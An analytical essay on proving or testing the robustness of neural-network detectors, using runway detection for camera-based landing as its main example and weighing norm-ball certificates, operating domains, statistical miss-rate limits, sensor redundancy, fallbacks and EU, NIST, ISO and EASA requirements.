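"All conditions" could mean every image within a perturbation budget of one original, a set called a norm ball. It could also mean every input in an operating domain, which is a stated range of light, weather, sensor noise and position. A weaker version sets a statistical limit on the miss rate within that domain.

Runway detection shows why a proof for a norm ball does not cover an operating domain. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide appears 30 pixels wide from 1,500 metres away and about 32 pixels wide from 1,400 metres, so each edge moves outwards by about one pixel. If the asphalt has a brightness of 0.3 and the grass on either side has a brightness of 0.6, pixels at the edges change by up to 0.3, more than nine times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

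The image leaves the norm ball once the edges move by a tenth of a pixel, which happens after about 10 metres of flight. At 70 metres a second, a certificate for one frame covers about 0.15 seconds of the approach. Covering the approach from 3,000 to 300 metres would take about 320 certificates for the change in distance alone. If height, sideways position and the aircraft's three angles each needed 100 settings, the number would rise to about 3 trillion for just one kind of light and weather.

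Haze also takes the image out of the ball. A simple formula for a hazy image is

(1 − h) · x + h · A

where x is the clear image, A is the brightness of the haze and h is the share of the view that it replaces. With A = 0.8 and h = 0.5, the asphalt brightens from 0.3 to 0.55, a change eight times the budget. Yet all levels of haze over one picture lie on a straight line between the clear image and a uniform grey one. A verifier needs only one variable, h, to check that line, compared with one variable per pixel for a norm ball. A condition with a simple formula can therefore be easier to verify than a small ball, although it changes the image far more.

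A proof for the operating domain would not cover the norm ball either, because the ball contains pixel patterns that neither haze nor a change of distance could produce. An attacker with access to the image file could use one of these patterns.

A statistical limit needs no formula for the images. If a detector finds the object in all of n independent trials, then with 95 percent confidence its miss rate is at most

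1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Three thousand trials without a miss support an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the miss rate, and a limit of one in a million takes 3 million trials. The trials must come from the same mix of conditions as later use. Frames from a single approach are so alike that 3,000 of them may provide little more evidence than one trial. A tester can set a separate limit for each condition so that good results in good weather don't hide misses in bad weather, but 50 combinations of light and weather would then need 150,000 trials in total for a limit of 0.1 percent each.

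Such a limit does not cover deliberate attacks. In a separate passage of the study by Gilmer and colleagues, co-author Ian Goodfellow points out that the images produced by the gradient-sign method occupy zero volume in the space of all images, so random sampling would practically never find one. But an attacker can compute them directly, and most of them fool an undefended network.

### Realistic attackers

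Gilmer and colleagues object that research on small perturbations has little to do with security. They found well over fifty papers on defences that give the attacker a random input and allow changes to it only within a norm budget. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that people can't notice, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a wide border.

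Their best-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to drive through a junction can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. No improvement to the detector would help, because the sign is no longer visible. Wind also blows signs over, so a self-driving car needs a way to cope with a missing sign even if nobody attacks it.

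They also tested a handwritten-digit network that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, the digits stayed legible but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a randomly oriented line across the image also caused errors, after a median of six attempts, and required no access to the network's internals.

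One simple attack is to submit unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Robustness training has made this attack easier. At the error rates of the CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison, it takes an average of about 16 attempts against the most robust network, compared with 200 against the most accurate one.

These objections weaken the case for norm budgets more than the case for verification. An attacker who can crop a video or cover part of a sign has far more freedom than a norm budget allows, so a norm certificate covers too little. Gilmer and colleagues recommend testing classifiers on kinds of change that the designers kept out of the training data, which is a step towards testing a whole operating domain. But if attackers seldom need faint perturbations, the fact that they exist is a poor reason to treat verification as urgent.

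One of their examples is less convincing for missed detections than for wrong labels. They argue that a driver gains nothing when software misreads a number plate, because a person then reviews the photograph. In their example, a sensor in the road triggers the camera, so a photograph exists even if the software fails. If the system instead relies on the classifier to detect vehicles, a miss may leave no record to review.

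### Describing the physical world

A formal proof needs a mathematical description of the inputs it covers, and no complete description of the physical world exists. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) call this a central difficulty in verifying a network that lands an aircraft by camera, because designers lack a model of how the image depends on the aircraft's position. They also note that existing verifiers handle only simple robustness properties. They solve this with an enlarged network, which lets them express questions about the whole landing as several robustness queries that existing verifiers can answer.

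A runway suits this approach because it is flat, has a known size and stays in place. But a proof based on a camera model covers only the images that the model generates, and real images differ from these. Norm balls could help, because a proof that also allows every pixel to differ from the modelled image by up to 8/255 covers any real image within that distance of a modelled one. Engineers would have to confirm by measurement that real images are that close, so part of the guarantee would still rest on testing.

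Pedestrians are much harder to describe. No formula covers every posture, coat, umbrella and partly hidden child, so the objection is well founded for them. A designer can still verify the detector under particular changes, such as all levels of haze over each test image, but only statistical evidence can support the claim that it finds pedestrians in general.

### The cost in accuracy

Verifying a finished network does not change its accuracy, but retraining it to be robust or easier to verify usually makes it less accurate. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that increases ordinary test errors should be presumed to make a system less secure.

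Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors here. An ordinary test set may not resemble the conditions of use, he argues, and errors that an attacker can find easily and repeat at will matter more than their share of all possible inputs suggests. He recommends estimating how often an attacker will be present and choosing the model accordingly. If a defence costs c percentage points of recall on ordinary inputs and gains a points on attacked ones, it reduces the total number of misses when the attacked share of positive inputs exceeds

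c / (a + c)

The same formula works for accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 network loses 5.9 points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains about 75 points under attack, so it makes fewer errors overall if attackers alter more than about 7 percent of the images. The true break-even point may be higher, because measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. A detector of malicious files might face attacks on 7 percent of its inputs, since criminals write all the files it is meant to find, but most detectors probably won't.

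### Independent sensors and safe fallbacks

A designer can also leave the classifier unchanged and protect the system around it. Gilmer and colleagues cite Apple's face recognition for unlocking phones, which combines an ordinary picture of the face with a depth map and a heat map. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. No current proof for a single camera guarantees a comparably low miss rate.

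The weak point of relying on two sensors is the assumption that they fail independently. Suppose fog is present 1 percent of the time, and each sensor misses 10 percent of pedestrians in fog and 0.01 percent otherwise. Each sensor then misses about one pedestrian in 900 overall. Both miss the same pedestrian about once in 10,000 cases, because fog impairs both sensors at the same time. Multiplying their overall miss rates would wrongly give about once in 830,000. A system that reacts when either sensor detects something also has the false alarms of both.

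An attacker can also target both sensors. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) reports that models that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text, may resist some attacks. It also reports that researchers have fooled such models by attacking every kind of data at once, and it lists testing these models as an open challenge.

A safe fallback is an action that avoids harm when the detector fails. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents safety nets as a way to certify neural networks. But a fallback needs a trigger, and a miss can provide one only in some tasks. An aircraft on approach should have a runway ahead. If the detector has not found it by a certain height, the aircraft can climb away, which uses extra time and fuel. A detector that looks for debris or people on the runway normally finds nothing, so a miss looks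 the same as a clear runway and cannot trigger the fallback. The case for verifying the detector itself is therefore much stronger for unexpected objects than for expected ones.

The network's own uncertainty is another possible trigger, and *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies it to camera-based landing. This can catch a detection the network is unsure of, but not an object it misses with high confidence.

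### What laws and standards require

The main European requirement is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and state their accuracy in their instructions. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those from their surroundings, and may achieve this through backup or fail-safe plans. The article requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", but it does not require a proof, a norm budget or a maximum miss rate.

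None of these duties applies yet, as of December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics and critical infrastructure. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, which would include a tumour detector sold as a high-risk medical device. Models already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late.

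Article 15 will not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, which includes cars and, since July, machinery. Instead, the safety laws for those products are to reflect the article's requirements. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in Article 15 and call for closer agreement between its legal terms and those of machine-learning research. The article's word "appropriate" leaves much for standards to define, including how many misses a detector may have and in what conditions.

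The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, gives a methodology for selecting and applying formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. Engineers still have to choose which property to prove, so a proof could cover a norm ball, a range of haze levels or something else.

NIST's taxonomy, which is not legally binding, lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the most promising defences against evasion. NIST warns that adversarial training and smoothing lower accuracy, and that formal verification takes a great deal of computation. It advises testing every defence against strong adaptive attacks.

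Aviation guidance comes closest to arguing for verification over a set of conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), wants evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that regulators ask applicants where the domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. EASA also accepts that some software tools may need no approval of their own if something independent fully checks their output, which supports the case for layered protection.

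Much of this guidance is still at the proposal stage. EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a further concept paper in June 2026. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a whole system's operation into a defined domain for the neural network inside it. For a runway detector, "approaches in daylight" would have to become ranges of distance, angle, brightness and haze before anyone could verify the network over those ranges or count its misses in each.
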